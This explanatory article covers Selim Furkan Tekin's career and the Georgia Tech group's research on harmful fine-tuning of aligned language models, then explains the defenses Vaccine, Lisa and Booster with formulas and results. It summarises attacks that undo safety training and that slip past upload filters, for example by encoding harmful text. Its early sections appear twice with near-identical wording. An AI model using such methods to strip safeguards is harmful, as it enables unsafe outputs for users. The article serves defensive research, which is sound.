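# Selim Furkan Tekin's work on defending aligned language models against harmful fine-tuning

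## Who is Selim Furkan Tekin, and what is harmful fine-tuning?

Selim Furkan Tekin is a machine learning researcher at Georgia Tech. Tekin's first-author papers are mostly about combining several AI models into one system, but Tekin also co-authors papers with a group that studies harmful fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on data that includes harmful examples, after which a model that used to refuse harmful requests answers them. Companies that let customers customize a model with their own data face this risk. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) write in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* that a few harmful items in a customer's upload can undo the company's earlier safety training.

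### Career and authorship

Tekin studied electrical and electronics engineering at Bilkent University in Ankara, for a bachelor's degree and then a master's under Suleyman Serdar Kozat. Tekin's homepage from about 2021 listed the main research subject as forecasting quantities that vary over space and time, such as weather and crime, and mentioned a full-time job as a data scientist at Databoss. Tekin's papers from those years include one on a weather model that processes a sequence of maps with a convolutional LSTM (a neural network that keeps a memory of earlier maps) and a 2020 paper on crime prediction with Fatih Ilhan as first author. *Spatiotemporal series analysis and forecasting*, an August 2022 Bilkent thesis advised by Kozat, covers the same two subjects and is very probably Tekin's. Tekin's GitHub account still features code for both.

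Ilhan and Tekin both went on to Georgia Tech, where they publish with Ling Liu. Georgia Tech describes Liu as a professor of computer science who directs the research programs of the Distributed Data Intensive Systems Lab. The bibliography page *Selim F. Tekin* lists at least 25 papers from 2020 to 2025, on subjects including attacks on object detectors and training across many separate devices. Tekin was still affiliated with Georgia Tech in March 2026. In *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, Tekin, Xu and colleagues (2026) take a pool of models that read both images and text, select a group whose mistakes overlap little, and fuse their answers. They report a gain of 8.09% over the best single model on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images. The author list gives no job titles, so Tekin may have been a doctoral student or on the staff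 at the time, and no later post is known.

In this field, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last usually leads the group. Tekin is listed in the middle on the safety papers. *Booster* (2024), which proposes a defense, is by Tiansheng Huang, Sihao Hu, Ilhan, Tekin and Liu, in that order. The same five are listed in the same order on the survey, on an earlier defense called Lisa, and on Virus, an attack that gets harmful data past a provider's filter. Tekin is also fourth on "Safety Tax", a 2025 paper about what a reasoning model loses through safety training. Vaccine, the group's first defense, is by Huang, Hu and Liu alone.

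Tekin is first author on LLM-TOPLA and H3Fusion, two 2024 papers on combining language models, and on a 2025 journal article about choosing which models to combine. The faculty page of Georgia Tech's Ling Liu lists that article among Liu's recent work, along with Booster, which the group presented as a talk at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The ideas about fine-tuning that follow are joint work with Huang as lead author, and the author lists do not show which parts are Tekin's.

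### How a model learns to refuse

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model will continue almost any prompt, including a harmful request. Safety alignment trains the model to refuse such requests. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts paired with the answers they want. For safety alignment, these are harmful prompts paired with refusals. Developers then adjust the model's weights in small steps to make those answers more probable. These steps reduce the loss, which is high when the model gives the example answer a low probability. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model on people's judgments of which answers are better.

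Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and computing power, so providers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a weight matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + sBA in place of W, where s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in Meta's Llama2-7B, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, the setting in the Booster experiments, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many.

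With fine-tuning-as-a-service, OpenAI and other providers let a customer upload example prompts and answers, then use SFT to train a customized copy of the model on them and host it. The provider does safety alignment once, before any customer uses the model, but repeats fine-tuning for every request. SFT makes the example answers more probable whether or not they are acceptable. If a customer's examples pair harmful prompts with compliant answers, the same training method that taught the model to refuse makes it more likely to comply.

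Providers could try to remedy this by aligning the model again after the customer's training, but they usually do not. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, repeating the whole alignment for each request costs too much and may undo part of the customer's training.

### The discovery in 2023

Several groups found the problem within weeks of one another, before the Georgia Tech group had published on it. In the survey, Huang and colleagues date the first of these papers, *Shadow Alignment*, to October 4, 2023. It subverted a model's alignment with 100 malicious examples. A day later, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to show that even ordinary, harmless training data could weaken a model's refusals. Yi and colleagues, also on October 5, produced the same failure by training on preferences between answers. At the end of the month, Lermen and colleagues produced it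 with LoRA, which made the attack cheap, and in November Zhan and colleagues removed RLHF protections through OpenAI's service.

OpenAI and Google responded with guardrail moderation, in which a classifier screens the uploaded data and removes harmful examples. Attackers then looked for data that would pass. Some encoded the harmful text, and others searched for the harmless examples that most damage a model's alignment. In early 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure computer code, which looks like an ordinary programming dataset, could make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

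### The threat model

The 2023 papers did not specify exactly what the customer and the provider each control, and Huang and colleagues set out to do so in the survey. The customer uploads *n* training examples, of which a share *p* (the harmful ratio) is harmful and the remaining 1 − *p* is ordinary task data. The customer chooses only the data. The provider controls the training method and all its settings, and may filter or change the data. In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues also assume that the harmful and ordinary examples are inseparable, meaning that the provider cannot simply pick out the harmful ones. The same setup covers accidental damage from harmless data when *p* is zero.

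The customer need not be malicious. Someone may assemble a dataset without checking it, which Huang and colleagues think is the more common case. They also describe a customer who wants to frame the provider. The customized model runs on the provider's servers, so the provider cannot easily deny responsibility for its answers. Huang and colleagues cite California's proposed SB 1047 as the kind of law that would make this dangerous for the provider, though the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

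The provider defends the model with an alignment dataset (harmful prompts with safe answers), and many proposed methods also use a harmful dataset (harmful prompts with harmful answers). For the test to be meaningful, the provider's harmful examples must differ from those in the attack. In the Booster experiments, the two sets contain different examples drawn from the same distribution, a public collection called BeaverTails. This setup favors the defense, since a real provider would not know what kind of harm the next customer's data contains.

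A defense has to keep the customized model safe while letting it perform well on the customer's task, so these papers report two numbers. To measure the harmful score, researchers give the model unseen malicious prompts and calculate the percentage of its answers that a moderation model flags as unsafe. A lower score is better. For Booster, Huang and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 such prompts. Fine-tune accuracy is the model's accuracy on held-out examples of the customer's task.

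The harmful score is somewhat imprecise. With 1,000 prompts, a score near 34 has a margin of error of about three points either way from the random choice of prompts alone. The classifier also makes mistakes. In a check for the survey, the BeaverTails moderation model labeled 7.71% of harmful items as harmless and 3.64% of harmless items as harmful. A gap of one or two points between methods therefore means little, but the effects below are far larger.

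### What happens to an undefended model

The Booster paper shows the attack with no defense in place. Huang and colleagues took Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and aligned it by SFT on 5,000 harmful prompts with safe answers. They then simulated a customer fine-tuning the model for SST2, a standard task of judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The customer's upload always had 1,000 examples, and only the number of harmful ones changed.

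| Harmful examples among 1,000 | Harmful score (%) | Fine-tune accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 81.5 |
| 50 | 21.9 | 91.7 |
| 100 | 33.7 | 93.1 |
| 150 | 49.3 | 92.7 |
| 200 | 61.7 | 92.9 |

With 100 harmful examples, the model gives an unsafe answer to about a third of malicious prompts, up from about one in 75. Accuracy on the customer's task also rises, from 81.5% to 93.1%, so a provider that checked only this figure would conclude that the contaminated run had gone better. A possible explanation, according to the paper, is that SFT alignment had overfitted, meaning the model had learned to refuse even harmless questions, which lowered its accuracy on film reviews.

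The size of the upload matters as well as the ratio. When 10% of the examples are harmful, the score rises from 13.6 with 500 examples to 33.7 with 1,000 and 74.0 with 2,000. Adding ordinary examples does not seem to weaken the effect of the harmful ones. Fifty harmful examples produced a score of 13.6 in an upload of 500 and 21.9 in an upload of 1,000. I would not rely heavily on that comparison, because the paper's tables show no spread across repeated runs, but 200 harmful examples show the same pattern, with a score of 61.7 in an upload of 1,000 and 74.0 in one of 2,000.

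## Who is Selim Furkan Tekin, and what is harmful fine-tuning?

Selim Furkan Tekin is a machine learning researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Much of Tekin's first-author work is about combining several AI models into one system. Tekin also co-authors papers with a group that studies harmful fine-tuning. This is the further training of a language model on data that includes harmful examples, after which the model answers harmful requests it used to refuse. Companies that let customers customize a model with their own data face this risk. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* how a few harmful items in a customer's upload can undo the company's earlier safety training.

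### Career and authorship

Tekin studied electrical and electronics engineering at Bilkent University in Ankara, first for a bachelor's degree and then for a master's under Suleyman Serdar Kozat. On a homepage from about 2021, Tekin described mainly researching how to forecast quantities that vary over space and time, such as the weather, and working full time as a data scientist at Databoss. The papers from those years include one on a weather model that reads a sequence of maps with a convolutional LSTM (a neural network that keeps a memory of earlier maps) and one from 2020 on crime prediction, with Fatih Ilhan as first author. *Spatiotemporal series analysis and forecasting*, an August 2022 Bilkent thesis with Kozat as adviser, covers both weather and crime and is very probably Tekin's. Tekin's GitHub account still features code for both.

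Ilhan and Tekin both went on to Georgia Tech, where they publish with Ling Liu. Georgia Tech describes Liu as a computer science professor who directs the research programs of the Distributed Data Intensive Systems Lab. The online bibliography *Selim F. Tekin* lists at least 25 papers from 2020 to 2025, on subjects as varied as attacks on object detectors and training across many separate devices.

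Tekin was still affiliated with Georgia Tech in March 2026. In *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, Tekin, Xu and colleagues (2026) select models whose mistakes overlap little from a pool that can read both images and text, and fuse their answers. They report a gain of 8.09% over the best single model on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images. The author list gives no job titles, so it is unclear whether Tekin was then a doctoral student or on the staff, and no later post is known.

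In this field the first author has usually done most of the work and the last usually leads the group. Tekin is listed between them on the safety papers. *Booster* (2024), which proposes a defense, has five authors: Tiansheng Huang, Sihao Hu, Ilhan, Tekin and Liu. The same five people, in the same order, wrote the survey, an earlier defense called Lisa, and Virus, an attack that gets harmful data past a provider's filter. Tekin is also fourth on "Safety Tax", a 2025 paper about what a reasoning model loses through safety training. Vaccine, the group's first defense, is by Huang, Hu and Liu alone.

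Tekin is the first author of LLM-TOPLA and H3Fusion, two 2024 papers on combining language models, and of a 2025 journal article about choosing which models to combine. Ling Liu's Georgia Tech faculty page lists that article among Liu's recent work, along with Booster, which the group presented as a talk at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The fine-tuning ideas described below are joint work, with Huang as lead author, and the author lists do not show which parts are Tekin's.

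### How a model learns to refuse

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model will continue almost any prompt, including a question about how to hide a body. Safety alignment is further training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts paired with the answers they want, then adjust the model's weights in small steps to make those answers more probable. These steps reduce the loss, which is high when the model gives the example answer a low probability. For safety alignment, the prompts are harmful and the answers are refusals. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model on people's judgments of which answers are better.

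Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computation and memory, so providers can use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + sBA, where B and A are thin matrices learned during training and s is a fixed scaling factor. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a common size in Meta's Llama2-7B, holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, the setting in the Booster experiments, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many.

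OpenAI and other providers offer SFT to customers as fine-tuning-as-a-service. A customer uploads example prompts and answers, and the provider trains a customized copy of the model on them and hosts it. The provider aligns the model for safety once, beforehand, and repeats the fine-tuning for every request. SFT trains the model to imitate the example answers whether or not they are acceptable. If the customer's examples pair harmful prompts with compliant answers, the model becomes more likely to comply, through the same kind of training that earlier taught it to refuse more often.

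Providers could try to remedy this by aligning the model again after the customer's training. Huang and colleagues write in the survey that providers usually don't, because repeating the whole alignment for each request costs too much and may erase some of what the model learned from that training.

### The discovery in 2023

Several groups found the problem within weeks of one another, before the Georgia Tech group published its first defense. Huang and colleagues' survey dates the first paper in its list, *Shadow Alignment*, to October 4, 2023. *Shadow Alignment* subverted a model's alignment with 100 malicious examples. A day later, Qi and colleagues reported that even ordinary, harmless training data could weaken a model's refusals, which they found using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Yi and colleagues, also on October 5, reported the same failure after training on preferences between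 answers. Lermen and colleagues produced it with LoRA at the end of the month, and in November Zhan and colleagues removed RLHF protections through OpenAI's service.

OpenAI and Google responded with guardrail moderation, in which a classifier screens the uploaded data and removes harmful examples. To pass the screen, some attackers then encoded the harmful text, while others searched for the harmless examples that would most weaken a model's safety. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure computer code could make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

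### The threat model

In the survey, Huang and colleagues set out to specify exactly what the customer and the provider each control, which the 2023 papers had not done. The customer uploads *n* training examples, of which a share *p* (the harmful ratio) is harmful and the other 1 − *p* is ordinary data for some task. The customer controls only this data. The provider controls the training method and all its settings, and may filter or change the data. The Booster paper also assumes that the harmful and ordinary examples are inseparable, meaning that the provider cannot simply pick out the harmful ones. When *p* is zero, the same setup covers accidental damage from harmless data.

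The customer need not be malicious. They may assemble a dataset without checking it, which Huang and colleagues think is the more common case. Huang and colleagues also consider a customer who wants to frame the provider. The customized model runs on the provider's servers, so the provider cannot easily deny responsibility for its answers. They cite California's proposed SB 1047 as the kind of law that would make this dangerous for the provider. The governor vetoed that bill in September 2024.

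The provider defends the model with an alignment dataset of harmful prompts and safe answers. Many of the proposed methods also use a harmful dataset, which pairs harmful prompts with harmful answers. For the test to be meaningful, the provider's harmful examples must differ from those in the attack. The Booster experiments use different examples for each but draw them from the same distribution, the public BeaverTails dataset. This assumption favors the defense, since a real provider would not know what kind of harm the next customer's data contains.

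A defense has to keep the model safe without hurting its performance on the customer's task, so these papers report two numbers. The harmful score is the percentage of the customized model's answers to unseen malicious prompts that a moderation model flags as unsafe (lower is better). For Booster, Huang and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 such prompts. Fine-tune accuracy is the model's accuracy on new examples of the customer's task.

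The harmful score is somewhat imprecise. With 1,000 prompts, a score near 34 has a margin of error of about three points either way from the choice of prompts alone. The classifier, the BeaverTails moderation model, also makes mistakes. In a check for the survey, it labeled 7.71% of harmful items as harmless and 3.64% of harmless items as harmful. A gap of one or two points between methods therefore means little, but an undefended attack raises the score by far more than that.

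### What happens to an undefended model

To test the attack with no defense in place, Huang and colleagues aligned Llama2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, by SFT on 5,000 harmful prompts with safe answers. They then fine-tuned it as a customer would, uploading 1,000 examples for SST2, a standard task of judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. They varied only how many of the 1,000 examples were harmful.

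| Harmful examples among 1,000 | Harmful score (%) | Fine-tune accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 81.5 |
| 50 | 21.9 | 91.7 |
| 100 | 33.7 | 93.1 |
| 150 | 49.3 | 92.7 |
| 200 | 61.7 | 92.9 |

With 100 harmful examples, the model gives an unsafe answer to about a third of malicious prompts, up from little more than one in a hundred. Accuracy on the customer's task also rises, from 81.5% to 93.1%, so a provider that checked only task accuracy would conclude that the contaminated run had gone better. The paper suggests that accuracy started low because SFT alignment may have overfitted, teaching the model to refuse even harmless questions.

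The size of the upload matters as well as the share of harmful examples. When 10% of the examples are harmful, the score rises from 13.6 in an upload of 500 to 33.7 in one of 1,000 and 74.0 in one of 2,000. Adding ordinary data does not seem to weaken the effect of the harmful examples. Fifty harmful examples produced a score of 13.6 in an upload of 500 and 21.9 in an upload of 1,000. The tables don't report the spread across repeated runs, so this comparison is tentative, but 200 harmful examples follow the same pattern (61.7 in an upload of 1,000 and 74.0 in one of 2,000).

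The harmful score varies widely with the model and the task. Under the same attack with 100 harmful examples, Google's Gemma2-9B reached 64.3 and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B 25.5. When the customer's task was grade-school mathematics instead of film reviews, Llama2-7B reached only 14.8. Huang and colleagues say in the survey that they chose a small learning rate (the size of each training step) partly because it keeps fine-tuning from raising the harmful score much. The Booster experiments use the same rate, so a customer whose job needed larger steps might do more damage than the table suggests.

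Harmful fine-tuning changes two of the model's losses. As the share of harmful data in the upload grows, the loss on the alignment dataset rises, which means the model is forgetting its refusals. Training on harmful data also lowers the loss on harmful answers, including ones that were not in the upload, so the model is generalizing from the harmful examples. Training on film reviews alone barely changed the harmful score. A defender can therefore try either to protect the refusals, as Vaccine and Lisa do, or to make the harmful examples harder to learn from, as Booster does.

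### Where a provider can intervene

In the survey, Huang and colleagues sort defenses by when the provider acts. The customer supplies only data, so the provider does the computing at every stage, but it has to do so much more often at some stages than at others.

An alignment-stage defense changes the original safety training so that the model better withstands later harmful fine-tuning. The provider runs this training only once. Huang and colleagues measured 0.54 hours for ordinary SFT alignment and 1.86 hours for alignment with Booster, while each later fine-tuning job took 0.10 hours either way. Spread over a million customer requests, the extra 1.32 hours adds about five thousandths of a second per request.

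A fine-tuning-stage defense changes the customer's training run, so it adds overhead to every request. Some methods penalize the model for drifting far from its aligned state. Others mix safety examples into the customer's data, or train under one standing instruction and deploy under another. Lisa is a fine-tuning-stage defense. In the same measurements, it raised memory use from 40.01 to 45.35 gigabytes per job and added no measurable time.

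Filtering the upload also happens at this stage. A filter with the error rates of the BeaverTails moderation model would miss about 8 of 100 harmful examples and discard about 33 of the 900 good ones.

A post-fine-tuning defense repairs the model after fine-tuning has damaged it, for instance by finding the weights most responsible for harmful answers and setting them to zero. The provider has to repeat the repair for each customized model. The latest version of the survey, which covers work up to February 2026, adds defenses at the pre-training stage, where developers filter harmful material out of the text the model first learns from. Only a company that trains its own model from scratch can use these pre-training defenses.

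Huang and colleagues decline to say which stage works best against which attack, and existing papers use methods too different to settle the question. Some papers test only harmful data and others only harmless data. Some researchers count the answers that a moderation model flags, some have GPT-4 grade harmfulness on a five-point scale, and some search the answers for set phrases. Many start from a model that its maker has already aligned, whereas Huang's group usually aligns the model itself so that it can track the alignment loss. Harmful scores from different papers therefore cannot be compared. Huang and colleagues call for a standard benchmark and consider the existing attempts, including TamperBench from 2026, incomplete.

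Huang and colleagues also want better filters, defenses for training on preferences, and methods that work across several stages at once. Some gaps concern the defenses' side effects. In their experience, a badly tuned attempt to unlearn harmful knowledge can leave a model that answers every prompt with the same single word. They would count either of two outcomes as success. The model might not learn the harmful examples during training, which is what several methods attempt. Or it might learn them fully and still refuse every other harmful request, which they know of nobody achieving so far.

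## How do Vaccine, Lisa and Booster try to preserve refusals?

Vaccine and Booster change the provider's one-time safety training, while Lisa changes how the provider fine-tunes the model on each customer's data. None of them involves searching a customer's upload for harmful examples. The methods also rest on different accounts of how harmful data damages a model. Vaccine's is about the model's internal representations, Lisa's is about how far the weights move during fine-tuning, and Booster's is about how fast the model learns from harmful examples.

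### Vaccine

A language model processes a prompt in layers. Each layer produces lists of numbers, called hidden embeddings, that the next layer takes as input. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) ran the same alignment data through Llama2-7B before and after fine-tuning and measured how far the embeddings had moved. The more harmful data the customer's upload contained, the further the embeddings moved. They call this harmful embedding drift and conjecture that it breaks the alignment because a shifted embedding may no longer carry the right information about the prompt.

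The drift comes from the change in weights. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and fine-tuning adds ΔW to that matrix, the output moves from Wx to Wx + ΔWx. The provider cannot know ΔW during alignment, because the customer's data has not arrived yet. Vaccine therefore prepares the model for the worst shift of a limited size:

min over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of L(w, ε)

In this formula, w is the model's weights, ε is a shift added to the embeddings of every layer, and ρ is the limit on the shift's total size. L is the loss on the alignment dataset with the shift in place. The inner maximization searches for the shift that most damages the safe answers, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights so that the model still gives those answers despite the shift.

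Finding the exact worst shift would be slow, so Vaccine approximates it. A small shift ε changes the loss by roughly ε · g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings (the direction in which the loss rises fastest). Under this approximation, the most damaging shift of size ρ is ρg/‖g‖. Because the limit covers all layers together, layers with larger gradients receive more of the shift.

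Each training step takes two passes through the model. In the first, the provider computes g on a batch of alignment data and works out the shift. In the second, it adds the shift to the embeddings, recomputes the loss and updates the weights to reduce it. The provider applies shifts only during alignment, and the customer's later fine-tuning is ordinary SFT.

The direction of the shift matters. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a gradient-based shift with ρ = 2 gave a harmful score of 49.0 and a task accuracy of 93.6%, while one setting of random noise gave 56.0 and 73.8%.

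In the main experiment, a customer fine-tunes Llama2-7B on 1,000 examples for the film-review task. With 5% harmful data, Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 52.6 to 42.8, its largest reduction (9.8 points). It also lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 93.0%. With 20% harmful data, it lowered the harmful score only from 60.0 to 56.6. Each harmful score comes from 500 test prompts and has a margin of error of about four points, so the smaller reduction could be due to chance.

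### Lisa

Vaccine is applied only before the customer's data arrives, and Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Lisa* that its protection can still fail when the customer's job takes many training steps. Lisa instead tries to preserve refusals during the job by also training the model on alignment data. Its simplest version, called Bi-State Optimization, alternates between K1 steps on alignment data and K2 steps on the customer's data. The aim is to reduce f(w) + u(w), where f is the loss on the alignment dataset and u is the loss on the customer's upload, including any harmful examples.

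With 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, ordinary SFT gave a harmful score of 51.6. Alternating 500 alignment steps with 500 steps on the customer's data lowered it to 46.0. But alignment steps use computing time without teaching the model the customer's task, so a provider would want few of them. With 100 alignment steps to every 900 customer steps, about half the gain disappeared. The score was 48.4 in one experiment and 49.0 in another, a difference that gives a rough idea of the noise between runs.

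Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to what they call excess drift. Each phase moves the weights toward a model that is good at only one of the two jobs. During 900 steps on the customer's data, the weights move far from the last checkpoint (the saved weights at the end of the previous phase), and 100 alignment steps cannot reverse this, so the alignment loss rises. The combined gradient of the two losses should shrink toward zero as training settles on a compromise, but it did so only when 900 of every 1,000 steps went to alignment, which was also the setting with the least drift.

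Lisa adds a penalty, called a proximal term, for moving away from the last checkpoint:

- alignment phase: minimize f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w_t‖²
- customer phase: minimize u(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − v‖²

The first phase starts from checkpoint w_t and ends at a new checkpoint, v, which anchors the second phase. The penalty pulls the weights toward the anchor with a force of ρ times their distance from it. This ρ is unrelated to Vaccine's ρ. The anchor moves every time the phase changes, so the weights can still change a lot over a whole job, but only a little at a time.

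Huang and colleagues prove that Lisa converges if ρ > L, where ρ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous phase's checkpoint and L bounds how quickly the gradient of either loss can change as the weights move. Training then approaches a pair of checkpoints, one for each phase, at which the gradients of the alignment loss and the customer's loss cancel. The proof assumes that each phase finds an exact solution, whereas in practice a phase is a few hundred noisy steps. Convergence also doesn't directly show that the model still refuses harmful requests. The customer's loss includes the harmful examples, so training could converge to an unsafe model.

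An ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time, separates the effects of alternation and the penalty. The upload again has 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful.

| Method | Harmful score (%) | Fine-tune accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 51.6 | 95.0 |
| Alternation alone | 49.0 | 95.2 |
| Penalty alone | 32.3 | 87.3 |
| Lisa (both) | 40.2 | 94.8 |

The aligned model had a harmful score of 33.9 before any fine-tuning, so the penalty alone kept it about as safe as it started. Using only the penalty also lowered accuracy by nearly eight points, because without alternation the anchor never moves from the starting model. Most of Lisa's safety gain therefore seems to come from the penalty, while alternation lets the model learn the task. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method that also ties the weights to a fixed starting model, had a harmful score of 41.8, close to Lisa's,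 but its task accuracy was far lower, at 11.6%.

### Booster

Booster returns to the alignment stage and uses a harmful dataset as well as an alignment dataset. Huang and colleagues define a harmful perturbation as one training step along the gradient of harmful data. A customer's upload causes many such steps, and each makes harmful answers more probable. Booster tries to produce an aligned model for which such a step achieves little. It minimizes

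f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

where f is again the alignment loss and h is the loss on the provider's harmful dataset. The expression w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖ gives the weights after a simulated harmful step of length α. The bracket is therefore the amount by which that step would reduce the harmful loss, and λ sets how heavily to penalize the reduction. The default settings are λ = 5 and α = 0.1.

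As an invented example, suppose the harmful loss is 2.0 and the simulated step would reduce it to 1.5. The penalty is then 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. If the step would reduce the loss only to 1.9, the penalty is 0.5. A fall from 4.0 to 3.9 would also give a penalty of 0.5, because Booster's penalty depends only on the size of the fall.

In effect, the penalty favors weights where the harmful loss has a small gradient. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) use a nearly identical term in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* and show that, for a small step, the harmful loss falls by about the step length times the gradient's length. With Booster's default settings, the penalty is therefore roughly half the length of the harmful gradient. In the invented example, the gradient's length would be about 5 in the first case and 1 in the second.

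To minimize the penalty exactly, the provider would have to calculate how the simulated step itself changes as the weights change. That calculation involves the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which has a row and a column for every weight the provider trains. Booster leaves this second-order term out. For a small α the omission matters little, because the omitted part shrinks with the square of α and the part that Booster keeps shrinks only in proportion to α. Each training step then needs three passes:

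1. Compute the gradient of the alignment loss, ∇f(w), on a batch of alignment data.
2. Compute the harmful gradient, ∇h(w), on a batch of harmful data.
3. Take the simulated step to w′ and compute the harmful gradient there, ∇h(w′).

The provider then goes back to w and makes the real update, against the direction ∇f(w) + λ[∇h(w) − ∇h(w′)].

SFT alignment raised the loss on harmful answers from 1.582 to 3.920, but Booster raised it only to 1.736, so Booster's model starts the customer's job closer to giving harmful answers. During an attack, however, its harmful loss falls slowly, while the SFT model's drops steeply and is well below Booster's after 2,000 steps. Huang and colleagues call Booster's low starting loss "a strange phenomenon" and only conjecture about its cause. The low starting loss is compatible with an objective that rewards flatness but not a high harmful loss.

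The Booster group had also tried to increase the harmful loss directly, as TAR does. TAR, a similar method that Tamirisa and colleagues released about a month before Booster, maximizes the harmful loss that remains after a simulated attack. When the Booster group tried to increase the harmful loss, it exploded and the model collapsed into repeating one word, so they settled on slowing its decrease.

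### Scores and costs

The Booster paper tests all three methods on Llama2-7B against the attack from the previous section, in which 100 of a customer's 1,000 film-review examples are harmful.

| Method | Harmful score (%) | Fine-tune accuracy (%) | Alignment time (hours) | Alignment memory (GB) | Memory per customer job (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 33.7 | 93.1 | 0.54 | 49.33 | 40.01 |
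| Vaccine | 28.3 | 93.7 | 1.06 | 50.52 | 40.01 |
| Lisa | 23.7 | 92.3 | 0.54 | 49.33 | 45.35 |
| Booster | 8.3 | 93.2 | 1.86 | 57.86 | 40.01 |

Booster's lead is far larger than the sampling error, and Booster loses no accuracy here. Alignment takes about twice as long with Vaccine as with SFT and more than three times as long with Booster, roughly in line with their two and three passes per step. Lisa adds time to every customer's job. In the Lisa paper, Huang and colleagues measured 8.3% more time than SFT for the same number of steps. On a job of 0.10 hours, that is about 30 seconds, too little to show clearly in the Booster paper's rounded timings. At that rate, Lisa's total extra time would exceed Booster's one-time 1.32 hours after about 160 jobs.

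Two features of the comparison favor Booster. Of the three methods, only Booster trains on harmful examples, and these resemble the ones in the attack. Lisa ran with ρ = 0.01, a hundredth of the default in its own paper, where a penalty that weak brought no benefit (a score of 50.0, against 49.0 with no penalty). The value came from the Booster paper's search over four settings, including that default, so the comparison did not simply handicap Lisa. Still, Lisa's results in this table may reflect little more than the effect of alternation.

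Nguyen and colleagues, who are not part of the Georgia Tech group, ran the same methods on the same model and task with 20% harmful data and averaged three runs. Fine-tuning with no defense (SFT) scored 36.3, Vaccine 44.2, Lisa 22.9 and Booster 14.3, where lower is better. These results support Booster's lead over Lisa, but Vaccine did worse than no defense.

Absolute scores from the Lisa and Booster papers cannot be compared because their aligned models start from different levels of safety. In the Lisa paper, the aligned model gives unsafe answers to 33.9% of malicious prompts before any customer trains it. In the Booster paper, aligned models start near 1% (1.5% for SFT and 0.7% for Booster, measured on Gemma2-9B). Lisa's 40.2% in its own paper is 6.3 points above its starting point, while Booster's 8.3% is about seven points above a much safer one. Alignment for Lisa used 10,000 safe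 examples from BeaverTails and a LoRA rank of 8, while alignment for Booster used 5,000 examples from an enriched version of the dataset and a rank of 32. Neither paper isolates which difference mattered.

A fairer measure of a defense is how much of the rise in harmful score it prevents. In the Lisa paper, Lisa reduces the rise from 17.7 points to 6.3, preventing nearly two thirds of it. In the Booster paper, the harmful score rises by about 32 points under SFT. Lisa prevents a little under a third of that rise, and Booster prevents almost four fifths.

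### Do the proposed causes explain the damage?

A defense can work even if the theory behind it is wrong, so these results do not show what breaks alignment. The evidence that harmful embedding drift is the cause is mostly correlational. In the Vaccine experiments, drift grew with the share of harmful data and began rising around step 1,000, shortly before the alignment loss rose. Vaccine reduced both drift and alignment loss. But embeddings are computed from the weights, so nearly any training that changes a model's answers will also move its embeddings. Drift may be part of how the damage happens, or only a sign of it. A stronger test would be to move a damaged model's embeddings back and see whether its refusals return.

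Total drift also seems too coarse a measure. *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applied Vaccine's shifts to different numbers of layers in a 32-layer model. Shifting about the first 20 layers gave a harmful score of 14.6, compared with 23.75 for shifting all 32. If drift were equally damaging everywhere, protecting every layer should have worked best. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a more specific kind of drift, in the internal directions that a model uses for refusing. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 10 harmful examples, harmful prompts activated those directions less and less, and the directions themselves moved as attacks succeeded more often. This narrows the hypothesis, but the evidence is also only correlational.

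The excess drift explanation has better support, because the proximal term limits drift directly and the harmful score falls. But a model held close to its aligned starting point will keep most of its old behavior, good or bad. The result shows that distance from that point matters, but it doesn't explain why refusals are lost so easily as the model moves away.

Booster attributes broken alignment to harmful perturbation, which comes close to restating the problem. A harmful perturbation is by definition a step that reduces the loss on harmful data, so such steps would be expected to make harmful answers more probable. Huang and colleagues wrote in an early abstract that harmful perturbation "should be the root cause" of the broken alignment. They changed this to "could be a probable cause" in the later abstract but kept the stronger wording in the body of the paper. The more informative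 findings are that the effect spreads to harmful prompts outside the uploaded data, and that a provider can slow it in advance.

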